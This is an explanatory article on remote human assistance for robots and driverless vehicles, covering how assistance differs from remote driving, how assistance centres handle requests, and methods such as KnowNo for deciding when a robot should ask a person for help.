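# Remote human assistance for robots: authority, verification and failure handling

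## What is remote assistance, and why do robots still need it?

Remote assistance is help that a person gives from a distance to a robot that cannot handle a situation. The robot usually stops, sends a request over a network with camera images or other data, and waits. A person looks at the data and answers with information, advice or permission, and the robot's own software turns the answer into movement. Driverless taxis, hotel delivery robots and warehouse robots all get this kind of help. The staff, software and procedures that handle the requests make up an assistance centre. The person who answers is called a remote assistant, though companies also use the terms agent, operator or tactician.

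*Tele-Assistance for Semi-Autonomous Robots* (Rogers and Murphy, 1993) describes an early case involving George, a mobile robot at the Georgia Institute of Technology. George was acting as a security guard and had to check whether a student's desk area in a cluttered room had changed since its last visit. In one trial it was facing the wrong part of the room, and its sensors gave conflicting evidence. Its software treated a broken sensor as a possible cause and ran diagnostics on the two conflicting sensors, but both were working. George had no other recovery step to try, so it signalled for help. The request included the type of failure, the robot's degree of belief in each sensor's evidence, and the images. An operator would see the video image first, beside a list of possible causes such as a blocked lens or electromagnetic interference, and might quickly notice that the robot was looking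 at the wrong thing. The sensor data were real, but the system had not yet been tried with a live operator.

### Assistance, driving and intervention

The usual definitions come from J3016, a standard for automated road vehicles by the engineering body SAE International. It defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" by a distant human to a vehicle travelling without a driver. This is meant to let the trip continue when the automated driving system (the on-board hardware and software that drives) "encounters a situation it cannot manage". Remote driving is the "real-time performance" by a remote driver of part or all of the driving task, including braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear. The definitions are less clear about which term applies when somebody draws a path on a screen and the car follows it.

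Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, propose a sharper test of whether a remote person is assisting a driverless car or driving it. The test depends on which of three stages of the car's software uses the person's information. At the "sense" stage, the software takes in data from cameras and other sensors, locates the car, identifies nearby objects and predicts where they will go. At the "plan" stage, it picks a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then the speeds along it. At the "act" stage, a controller carries out the plan through the steering, throttle and brakes. If the car uses the person's information only to sense or plan, the person is assisting and the car is still driving. If the information goes straight to the controller or the actuators, the person is driving.

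So a person is assisting when they tell the car what another road user's hand gesture means or approve an overtaking manoeuvre. Clicking a few waypoints that software joins into a path is also assistance, provided the car can still check, replan or refuse the path.

A remote person can use a steering wheel and pedals and still be assisting a car rather than driving it. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that detects something ahead that it cannot interpret, perhaps a shadow or a road marking that its software has mistaken for an obstacle. The remote person uses the wheel and pedals to show whether they would drive around it or straight over it. These inputs do not move the car. Its software infers from them only that the patch is safe to drive over, and the car then drives on by itself.

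To apply the test, one has to know where in the software the operator's input ends up, which can't be seen by watching the operator. The test also assumes that the software has separate stages, but some driving systems use a single neural network to turn camera images into a planned path. This is probably less of a problem than it seems, because the test depends only on whether a command reached the controls without passing through the car's own planning, and one can still ask that about these systems.

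Neither a job title nor a steering wheel reliably shows whether someone is a remote assistant or a remote driver. Tesla told US senator Ed Markey in a letter that its "remote assistance operators" may take direct control of a robotaxi, at up to ten miles per hour, once every other measure has failed, according to Futurism's March 2026 article *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. They are remote drivers while they have direct control. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, says its assistants give advice that the car's system can use or reject, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*.

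A remote driver works from camera images that arrive late. This delay is called latency, as is the time a command takes to reach the robot. The vehicle may keep some protection of its own. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that overrides the remote driver's input. This is an on-board check, a test that the robot runs on an instruction before or while carrying it out. Such checks are possible in remote driving as well as in remote assistance.

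*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) adds remote intervention, a category that other frameworks often omit or fold into the rest. In a remote intervention, a person overrides the vehicle with a single command rather than advising or steering it. They may release it to start, order a safe stop, switch it off or sound the horn. Using the indicators counts as remote driving, because a driver needs them to drive. Shi and colleagues instead count a remote shutdown after a defect as assistance. The separate term is worth keeping because the vehicle carries out a shutdown command without having to interpret or evaluate it.

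Remote monitoring means watching the robot's data without influencing its movement. A remote driver has to monitor all the time. According to Shi and colleagues, a remote assistant can approve a manoeuvre and then look away, as long as the car stays within the conditions in which its makers designed it to work by itself (its "operational design domain" in vehicle standards). If the assistant takes the car outside those conditions, for instance by telling it to ignore an object it has detected, the car may no longer avoid collisions reliably, and the assistant must keep watching.

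A vehicle that cannot continue should enter a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state that reduces the danger, usually a stop. German law requires a driverless vehicle to be able to reach that state on its own and to notify its human supervisor.

The mission is separate. It is the task someone sent the robot to do, including its goal, its destination and when to give up. Shi and colleagues exclude choosing a new route from their framework, while 5GAA, an industry association for connected vehicles, includes it in remote operation.

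Direct teleoperation is the counterpart of remote driving for robots other than vehicles. The robotics company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot. Customers can schedule sessions in which an employee in California operates the robot and sees through its cameras. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* calls this a "remote-assistance feature", but it is direct teleoperation if the test for cars also applies to homes.

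### From tele-assistance to hotel robots

In early telerobotics, one person sat at a console and operated one robot. Rogers and Murphy wanted to improve on this arrangement, citing narrow communication links, transmission delays, tired operators, and more sensor data than anyone could follow. In their design, the robot detects a failure, then tries to classify it and recover on its own. If that does not work, it sends a request for help with a log of what it has already ruled out.

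On the human side, a second program selects and enhances the data. In one scenario, a single ultrasonic sensor in a ring of 24 began to return wildly varying distances, and the robot could not identify which one was at fault. A list of distances in feet is hard for a person to read, but plotting them around a circle makes the faulty sensor much easier to see. In another scenario, somebody turned off the lights. The robot correctly concluded that its surroundings had changed, but still needed a person to get it going again.

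Rogers and Murphy expected this arrangement to let one operator supervise several robots. They also proposed storing each solved problem as a case that other robots could use. Later research on collaborative control extended the dialogue, with robot and human working through problems by question and answer.

In 2009 Tom Benson, director of the research group Readybot, argued in MIT Technology Review's *Teleoperated Design Revealed for Assistant Robots* that robots with human backup could be cheaper and less capable, and so reach the market much sooner. When Readybot's prototype cleaning robot met a tricky job, such as opening a cabinet door, it sent a request to a remote supervisor, who chose or adjusted a prepared script, wrote a new one, or took over completely. The plan relied on a high fan-out, meaning that one person could serve many robots without performance falling below a set level.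 Readybot's software could handle one real robot and up to nine virtual ones, which is weak evidence that one person could serve a large fleet.

Goldberg and Kehoe's *Cloud Robotics and Automation* (2013), a survey of what robots could gain from the internet, uses the term "call centers" for a future scenario in which robots detect their own errors and then get human guidance on demand. This reverses the practice of telephone companies, which had made people talk to machines when they needed support. Goldberg and Kehoe connected the scenario with crowdsourcing, where researchers were already paying strangers online to identify objects so that a robot could grasp them. A later review, *A Survey of Research on Cloud Robotics and Automation*, also lists error recovery among the tasks that use human skill.

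By then hotels were becoming a market for remote assistance. Savioke, a Californian company that now trades as Relay Robotics, had delivery robots in hotels and hospitals from 2015 and used outside companies to help support them. Bell and Howell's *Enhancing the Robot Room Service Experience* advertises remote monitoring and round-the-clock support for Savioke's North American customers. Cognicept, a Singapore start-up whose work is better documented, covered all 60 of Savioke's hotel robots. It had 14 remote operators at its Singapore centre in 2019, according to *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop* in Communications of the ACM. When an alert showed that a robot was in trouble, one of them opened a view through its cameras.

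Their next step could fall under any of the three headings above. Cognicept's chief executive, Michael Sayre, told The Robot Report in November 2019 that the most common failures were lost position and safety lockout. When a robot had lost its position, an operator matched its sensor readings to the map, which is assistance at the sense stage. When a robot had bumped into a shoe too low for its laser scanner and shut itself down, an operator unlocked it, which is an intervention. When a robot was stuck, an operator could steer it out, which is direct teleoperation.

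Cognicept, which sells the service, hoped to cut failure rates from around 25%, in some cases, to 1%. This is the company's expectation rather than a measured result, so it is not evidence that such centres work that well.

Sayre estimated that it takes 300 to 500 robots to keep one person fully employed. On that estimate, Savioke's 60 robots would have filled between an eighth and a fifth of one job, so it made sense to share a centre with other companies. But Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, pointed out to Communications of the ACM that a company that outsources its interventions loses direct knowledge of when its robots need help, and the chance to learn from it. Starship Technologies, which had 200 delivery robots in service, kept the work in-house. Cognicept merged with the Singaporean firm Kabam Robotics in 2022, and Enterprise Singapore's *Upskilling for robots*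 reports that Cognicept's software became the basis of the system Kabam's customers use to run their own fleets.

### Why better robots still send requests

Robots still need remote assistance partly because even rare failures add up across a large fleet. If a fleet attempts N tasks a day and each fails with probability p, its assistance centre can expect about N × p requests a day. If p halves while the fleet doubles, the staff are as busy as before. Relay Robotics reports a delivery success rate of 99.8% from a 2025 hospital pilot with 50 deliveries a day, which is one failure every ten days. A thousand hospitals with the same success rate and number of deliveries would produce a hundred failures a day.

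The value of p also does not fall steadily, because a growing fleet goes to new places. Waymo's cars keep running into situations for which they have no script as the company spreads to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Each such situation may be very rare, but the total can still be large. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, says in The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* that even very advanced systems cannot foresee everything that happens on a road. He expects people to have a role in how the vehicles behave "for the foreseeable future".

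Homes vary even more than streets, but the software for home robots is improving fast. Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes they had never entered, and they completed 56% of trials of tidying, folding towels and making beds, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. In Huh, Gu and colleagues' *HomeBody* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model Astra directs a humanoid around a kitchen with no training for that room, and chooses a different next step when an action fails. The humanoid's predefined skills include opening a drawer, whereas Readybot's robot had to call for a person's help with a cabinet door. Software is taking over work that once went to remote assistants, and the requests that remain will tend to be more unusual.

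Assistance centres speed up robots' progress towards working without help. Cognicept was training software on its operators' past interventions so that the software could try a fix before a person got involved. Symbotic's *Teleoperations* presents remote help as a way for the company's warehouse robots to learn to recover by themselves. Shi and colleagues report that researchers see remote operation as a "bridging technology", which suggests that the need for it will one day end.

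Outsiders can't easily tell whether robots' reliance on remote assistance is now shrinking. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* reported in 2026 that seven driverless-vehicle companies, including Waymo and Tesla, had declined to tell Senator Markey how often people help their vehicles. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told reporters that companies keep quiet because the numbers would show "how not-capable these systems really are". That is her interpretation of their motives, and commercial rivalry would also explain their silence.

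Better perception and planning will not eliminate every request for assistance, because some requests are for permission. Under German law, a driverless vehicle that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must be able to stop safely and notify its supervisor, who may then approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes. The vehicle may need this approval even if it has interpreted the scene correctly. Other requests require someone on site. At a wedding, a drunk guest carried one of Savioke's robots up to his room, where his friends posed for pictures with it. Cognicept's operator in Singapore saw strange error codes, then the party through the robot's camera, but could only tell the hotel staff where to collect the robot.

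## How does an assistance centre work, step by step?

In July 2018 the telecommunications company AT&T filed a patent application for an assistance centre that could serve many kinds of robot. *Providing Logistical Support For Robots* (Zavesky, Gibbon and colleagues, 2020) describes how the centre would handle a request, from the first sign of trouble until other robots can reuse the solution. The application is a proposal and doesn't show that AT&T built any of this.

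The main example is a robot sent to repair faulty equipment at a remote cell tower. Without a centre, a stuck robot might send a video clip or an error log to a technician, who might then have to travel to the tower to find the cause. The centre is meant to avoid the cost and delay of that journey.

### AT&T's proposal, from fault to repair

The application uses "error" for anything unknown or unexpected that the robot meets during its task. At the tower, for example, the equipment may be in a condition the robot has no repair for, or a fault may persist after the robot has tried to repair it. Slow work can also count as an error, and a robot that falls well below the fleet's average can report itself.

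The robot then gathers evidence. It can film and photograph the equipment and measure the temperature. It can add its coordinates, the weather, nearby trees or mountains, the equipment's technical specifications, and any recordings from before the fault. It can also repeat its failed repair on camera so that a technician can see what happened. Repeating the repair might worsen the damage, a risk that Zavesky and colleagues do not discuss. Other nearby robots and fixed sensors can contribute their recordings.

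All this goes to the centre as a query. The query can include the location, the type of equipment and the severity of the fault, which help a technician decide what to deal with first. If several robots report similar faults at once, the centre can merge their queries and pool the evidence.

The centre can start by searching its records of past errors, using the evidence to narrow the search. If another robot has already fixed the same fault, the tower robot can try that repair without involving a person. The centre can also consult a second robot, particularly one that has reported a similar problem. The two robots may have different bodies, so software adapts the solution. It might turn a repair that works for a robot with an arm into a series of actions for a robot without one.

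A technician can also take the query. The centre uses the evidence to build a virtual or augmented reality simulation of the tower, which the technician explores. The technician can type, speak or gesture, and software translates each command for the particular machine, so "rotate left" becomes an instruction to one motor on one wheel. Other software then limits the movement to what the robot's surroundings allow. In a narrow corridor or on a wet floor, the robot would turn less far than the technician asked, and it might be allowed to brush against a chair but not a wall. The technician can use these commands to teleoperate the real robot directly or to work out a repair that the robot then carries out itself.

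Before delivery, the centre can test the repair in the simulation to see whether it is likely to work. This step is optional and does not appear in any of the application's 20 claims, which define the legal protection AT&T was seeking. The test is also only as reliable as the evidence behind the simulation. For example, the simulation would not include a corroded bolt that no camera captured.

The robot then attempts the repair. If the fault persists, the robot can collect more evidence and query the centre again. If the repair works, the centre stores it, and the technician can add tags and note the minimum evidence needed to diagnose the fault next time. The centre or the robot can send the repair to similar machines, including ones that have never reported the fault.

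### What the proposal leaves open

Zavesky and colleagues do not say who approves a solution. A technician may pick the best of several solutions that robots suggested, but a stored solution can go from the database to the robot without anybody looking at it. They mention consent only for merging queries, which may require the agreement of whoever submitted them.

They also do not say who may change the task. In their other example, a user sends a robot to buy four ripe pears, but the shop has only two. A stored solution might tell the robot to buy the two pears and add two apples or mangoes. The user might well want a say in that change to the mission, but the design does not require the robot to ask. The same gap could matter more at the cell tower, where a repair might mean switching off equipment that customers are using. The application has no rule for whether the technician, the tower's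 owner or somebody else should decide.

The application doesn't define success either. Its two flowcharts, one for the robot and one for the centre, both include a step for determining whether the solution worked, but the application specifies neither a test nor who judges the result. This is a serious omission because the system spreads successful repairs to other machines, so a repair that only silenced an alarm could reach a whole fleet.

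Both flowcharts end only when the error is resolved. Neither specifies a maximum number of attempts or a safe state in which the robot waits. A car in a traffic lane often can't keep trying indefinitely, though a robot at a cell tower perhaps can.

### Asking before the robot needs the answer

AT&T's robot requests help after something has gone wrong. *Methods and systems for distributing remote assistance to facilitate robotic object manipulation* (Straszheim, Nusser and colleagues, 2016), a patent granted to Google, instead describes a box-moving robot arm whose control system sends questions about boxes before the arm reaches them.

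The control system scans a stack of boxes, estimates the position of each box's edges, and gives its estimates a confidence score. It divides the stack into regions and requests help with those where its confidence is low. The requests go into a queue, ordered by when the arm will need each answer. Requests about boxes at the top usually come first. In one example, a request about leaning boxes gets higher priority because they might fall if the arm moved their neatly stacked neighbours first.

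A remote assistant sees one region on a tablet, with the estimated box outlines drawn over the image. They can accept the outlines, order a new scan, drag an edge to the right place or outline a box that the system missed. For other requests, they move the point where the gripper will take hold, number the boxes in the order the arm should pick them up, or adjust the arm's path. A request can have a deadline, shown as a countdown on the screen.

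Since each request covers only a few boxes, several people can work on the same stack at once. The system can also send an important or difficult request to several people and combine their answers. Afterwards it rates each person by whether the robot succeeded with their advice and how long they took to reply, and it can send later requests to the people with the best ratings. These ratings could be unfair, since an arm with a weak grip can drop a box even when the advice was good.

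AT&T's queue helps a technician find the most serious fault, while Google's is designed to keep the robot arm moving. If a person's answer arrives before the arm reaches the box, the robot loses no time. This requires the robot to predict what it will need help with, which is much easier when its camera faces a stack of boxes than when it is driving in city traffic.

Menon, Sun and Brantner (2021), in *Autonomous Robot With On Demand Teleoperation*, add a fallback for late answers. Their patent application, for the robotics company Dexterity, describes a robot that has to pick up items A, B and C but has no way of grasping C. It asks a person about C while it picks up A and B. If it reaches C before the person has answered, it asks for help again.

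### An ordinary request at Waymo

Waymo uses its assistance centres daily, and most public accounts of them come from the company. The replies to Senator Markey include Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), written for the driverless-truck company Aurora. Waymo's letter gives the most detailed description of how an ordinary request proceeds.

A request begins when the car meets something ambiguous. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with unusually arranged traffic cones, where the car might ask which lane the cones are meant to close. The car may send a request even if it could confidently proceed without an answer. Software then matches the request with an available assistant certified for that type of question.

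The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. On average, an answer reaches the car within seconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way connection delay of about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, so most of the wait is probably the assistant looking at the scene and entering a reply. The assistant then returns to a general pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

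Some questions are simple, such as whether anyone is in the car or whether it needs cleaning. Others affect what the car does in traffic. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hit.

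An assistant can also influence the car's path by marking a lane as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, proposing a path. In an example from Waymo, a car faced a truck on a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars do not normally drive across private driveways, but the assistant's guidance helped this one make enough room for the truck to get through. Assistants also help to move cars after a crash. The NTSB reports that when a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the curb.

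The car does not have to follow a suggested path at once. In a video that Waymo cites in its letter, the car delays taking a route that an assistant has suggested because a cyclist is about to enter the same space. Once the road clears, the car backs up, the assistant again proposes that it merge, and it does. AT&T's proposed centre would test a repair in a simulation before sending it, while Waymo's car evaluates the advice on the road, where the scene may have changed since the assistant last looked. Waymo chose the video, so it shows that a car can hold back but not how reliably it does so.

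After sending a request, the car keeps trying to resolve the situation itself, and Waymo says that it succeeds in the vast majority of cases before an assistant replies. For some requests, though, the car waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from an assistant that it is safe to proceed, and stay where they are until they get it. In these cases, the assistant's answer works more like permission than advice.

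During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent far more of these requests than usual, and answers took longer. Waymo has since added a way to mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and should reduce how often they need to ask. This resembles AT&T's idea of merging similar queries, since one piece of information can serve many vehicles.

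### How other car companies do it

At Motional, another driverless-taxi company, the car proposes a plan first. For instance, when it meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends its plan to the centre. The remote assistant can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked area. According to Motional's letter, the car still will not proceed if it detects an object in the way. May Mobility's assistants also approve or suggest driving choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour.

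Approving a plan is quicker than drawing one, and it makes the car less likely to receive a path it can't follow. But a person who is shown one reasonable plan may not think of a better one. Motional's assistants can at least propose an alternative, rather than only approve or reject the plan.

Motional also says that the paths its assistants have reviewed can become training data for the whole fleet. AT&T's centre would have passed a stored repair from one robot to another, whereas Motional applies what it learns by changing the cars' software. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles. The figure is now about 6%, and the company attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. Because these are shares of the total, they show that the reasons for remote interactions have changed but don't show whether the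 number of interactions has fallen.

### Symbotic's warehouse robots

Symbotic's warehouse robots carry cases of goods through a dense storage structure at more than 20 miles per hour. A spill, an open flap or a badly aligned case can stop a robot, but it usually recovers by itself. When a robot couldn't recover, staff used to have to shut down a small section of the system and climb in.

Now an operator outside the structure can often do the job. They replay the robot's own attempt to recover, view the problem from several angles through its cameras, and guide the robot along ten axes of motion until the case is on a shelf or in the robot's carrying bay. They also receive sensor data such as the forces in its motors, because the cameras don't show how hard the robot is pushing. This is direct teleoperation, and it needs a fast connection.

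Symbotic reports that operators can now correct nearly 90% of "recovery situations" in this way. The company does not say how many cases there were or how often robots get stuck. If the figure is right, around one case in ten still needs someone to enter the structure.

In both Symbotic's service and AT&T's plan, the robot tries first, a person reviews a recording of the attempt, and the solution helps other robots later. The main difference is that Symbotic's operator finishes the job by hand instead of sending back a solution for the robot to carry out.

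### The forms an instruction can take

An instruction can be anything from a single fact to continuous control of the robot's movements. Menon and colleagues' robots could ask for almost every kind of instruction. A robot that has to fetch a glass cup but can't find it shows a person the objects on the table, and the person clicks on the cup. A robot that can join parts in pairs but has no information about the order asks for the sequence. Others ask the person to choose the best of a few strategies, or to check the robot's estimate of where an object is.

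Menon and colleagues favour yes-or-no questions where possible, because confirming an estimate is much easier than pinpointing the centre of an object. But the robot has to ask the right question, because someone who can only answer yes or no cannot say that the robot has misunderstood the scene. Menon and colleagues partly deal with this by having the robot explain why it is stuck, for example that two attempts to grip an object failed and the object may be soft.

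A robot can still do part of the work while a person controls it directly. In one example, a robot can't find a fridge that someone has moved, so a person steers it there with a joystick, and the robot corrects its path if the person steers towards a wall. In another, a person guides a robot's hand towards a hole while the robot keeps the hand at the right angle and pressing with the right force. The robot may also take back control once it has a strategy for continuing alone.

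Car companies set narrower limits on direct control. Tesla's remote operators can take over only when the car is moving at two miles per hour or less. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a high-speed lane to the shoulder. A specially trained assistant uses it to prompt the car to creep forward at two miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

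A few commands do not tell the robot how to move, such as those in Tesla's letter for unlocking the doors, restarting the car's systems and changing its destination. A new destination changes the mission, and the letter does not state whether the passenger has to agree. The table below covers the instructions that help a robot continue its current mission.

| Form of instruction | Example | What it leaves the robot to decide |
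|---|---|---|
| Label | "This object is the cup", or "these cones close the left lane" | What to do with the information, and all of its movements |
| Yes or no | Confirming that it is safe to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out | When and how to move. The robot has also chosen the question. |
| Choice among plans | Approving the car's plan, or picking one of several ways to grasp an object | Which plans to offer, how to carry out the chosen one, and whether it is still safe when the time comes |
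| Path | Proposing a route around a truck on a narrow street | Its speed and timing, and whether to follow, delay or refuse the path |
| Direct control | Guiding a warehouse robot along ten axes to put a case on a shelf | Little or nothing, apart from any built-in limits on speed, force or collisions |

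## When should a robot stop and ask for help?

An assistance centre can only help with problems that somebody or something detects. The Waymo car in Austin got a wrong answer about the school bus, but its request gave a person the chance to prevent the mistake. If the car's software had confidently classified the bus as a parked van, it would have driven past without asking. The software in a Cruise driverless taxi misjudged a collision just as confidently in October 2023, when the taxi dragged a pedestrian.

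A request for help can start in three ways. The robot may detect that it is blocked, for example because it has not moved for some time. It may be able to continue but be unsure which of two readings of the scene or its instructions is right. Or a separate monitor, either a person or a program, may detect a problem that the robot's main software has missed.

### Weighing a mistake against a delay

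The basic rule is to ask when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of asking. If p is the probability that the robot's next action is wrong, C is the cost of that mistake and c is the cost of asking, the robot should ask when

p × C > c.

Suppose the robot has a 2% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost $1,000, and the delay while a person answers costs $5. The expected cost of going ahead is 0.02 × $1,000 = $20, which is more than the cost of the delay, so the robot should ask. With these costs, it should carry on alone only if its chance of error is below 0.5%. If the mistake would cost $100, the expected cost is $2 and asking isn't worth the delay.

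*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites Eric Horvitz's 1999 work as an early argument for this kind of reasoning about when software should act and when it should consult the user.

This version of the rule assumes that the person is always right. If the person errs with probability r, asking only reduces the chance of error from p to r, so the robot should ask when (p − r) × C > c. In the example, asking saves 10 if r is 1%, which is still worthwhile. If r is 1.6%, asking saves only 4, and the robot should continue alone.

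The hard part is estimating p, because software is often confident when it is about to make a mistake. If the robot estimates its chance of error at 0.1% when it is really 2%, it calculates an expected cost of 1 and goes ahead. Much of the research on asking for help is about estimating p more accurately or managing without an estimate.

### Blocked robots

A robot can detect that it is blocked with little more than a clock and a measure of its own movement. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used two such fixed rules for a robot exploring under remote supervision. One raised an alert when the robot had moved less than four centimetres in over 12 seconds, and the other when it had covered no new ground for ten seconds.

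Neither rule accounts for whether a person could help. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained an alternative on records from 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much after a person stepped in. It sends alerts mostly when the robot is unlikely to get far by itself, and more often when help is likely to work.

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions each, while also checking the objects it had detected.

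| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and new progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

More than half of the alerts from the fixed rules led to no useful intervention. Some of these may have been good alerts that the participant ignored, since the measure counts those as failures too. Participants did not rate the learned alerts as more useful or trust the robot more with them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fixed rules are easier to understand because they trigger alerts when the robot visibly stops. Most participants were novices, so professional assistants might gain less from the learned alerts.

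### Robots that can't tell what they are looking at

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBot robots, which run errands in office buildings, were already asking people nearby to press lift buttons and hold the doors. *Web-Based Remote Assistance to Overcome Robot Perceptual Limitations* (Ventura, Coltin and Veloso, 2013) proposed that a CoBot should also identify what it cannot recognise and ask a remote person about it. For example, somebody might ask the robot to find "my mug" when it does not know what that mug looks like.

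In the version Ventura and colleagues built, a remote user looks through the robot's camera, draws a rectangle around the mug and types a label. Software stores the mug's visual features in a database that all the CoBots share, so each of them can then recognise it. The user had to start the exchange, because they left the connection to the robot's task planner for later and a CoBot could not yet interrupt an errand to ask about an object. A robot can easily check whether its database has an entry for the mug, but detecting that it has matched the entry to somebody else's mug is much harder.

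Researchers at the University of Maryland had a Baxter factory robot estimate its confidence that it could complete a task, according to IEEE Spectrum's *We Need Robots That Are Smart Enough to Ask for Help*. If its confidence was low, the robot called a remote person for tips. A method called KnowNo offers a way to use data to decide how low a robot's confidence should be before it asks for help.

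### How KnowNo decides

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method developed at Princeton University and Google DeepMind for robots that plan with a large language model. In one example, somebody tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, for an option not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the program reads the probability the model gives each letter.

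These probabilities are unreliable because language models are often confident when they are wrong. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable probabilities into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. The method needs a calibration set of N example situations in which a person has marked the correct step. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct step, so a high score means the model did badly.

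The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε. The program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets q to the score at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every step that the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

With 400 examples and an acceptable failure rate of 15%, the position is 401 × 0.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st score is 0.8, the robot keeps every step with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks which to use. If the metal bowl gets only 10% and no other step reaches 20%, the robot uses the plastic one without asking.

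This works when the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st score is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, even if the model is bad at the task.

Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that one calibration set can serve for many new tasks. For tasks with several steps, they base each example's score on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task rather than each step separately.

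### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete at least a chosen share of new tasks, counting those in which a person helped. The guarantee is an average across tasks, so the robot could do much worse on one type of task if it does better on others. It also treats all failures alike, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting an apple in the wrong bin. The rule based on p × C would make the robot much more careful with the bowl.

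*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that KnowNo limits the risk of failure without verifying any individual action. The paper gives ambiguous instructions as a case where this helps, because the robot cannot check which meaning the user intended.

The guarantee's most important assumption is that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so it does not cover a robot that was calibrated in an office kitchen and then moved to a workshop. This seriously limits its use in remote assistance, where the situations that matter most are often ones nobody thought to include in the calibration. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the model's description of the scene includes all the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses.

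The last assumption failed in one of the experiments. A mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%, produced a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. It asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% for a simpler method that used the model's raw probabilities and was adjusted to reach the same planning success. Without help, the robot completed 51% of the tasks.

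In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues designed the tasks to be ambiguous, so a robot doing ordinary work might ask much less. Still, an assistance centre could not serve many robots if each needed a person's help with nine tasks out of ten.

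A weaker language model also makes the robot ask for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters in the multiple-choice questions, the kitchen planner still got 87% of plans right, but it asked for help in 86% of cases.

### Later work on KnowNo's weaknesses

KnowNo does not ensure that the robot asks at the right times. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 1,000 pairs of written kitchen tasks, each with one clear and one ambiguous version. The robot should ask about some ambiguities, such as which of two mugs the user wants, but needs only common sense to resolve others, such as whether to use the toaster to toast bread.

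KnowNo and two other conformal methods mostly either always asked for help or never did, regardless of the kind of task. A simpler method, in which the model proposed one action and labelled itself certain or uncertain, predicted what the user wanted more accurately in most cases. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, all now old, so the results may be a poor guide to current ones. Still, KnowNo's good results on its original tasks, which Ivanova and colleagues reproduced, did not carry over to harder ones.

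Training can reduce needless questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) penalise a model during training when it gives a wrong action enough probability to stay in the set of candidate actions with the right one. They tested a small language model on errands in a simulated grid, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. With a target of 95%, the model asked questions at 12.7% of steps after ordinary training and 9.7% after CoFineLLM's training. Both versions completed 98.7% of missions with help.

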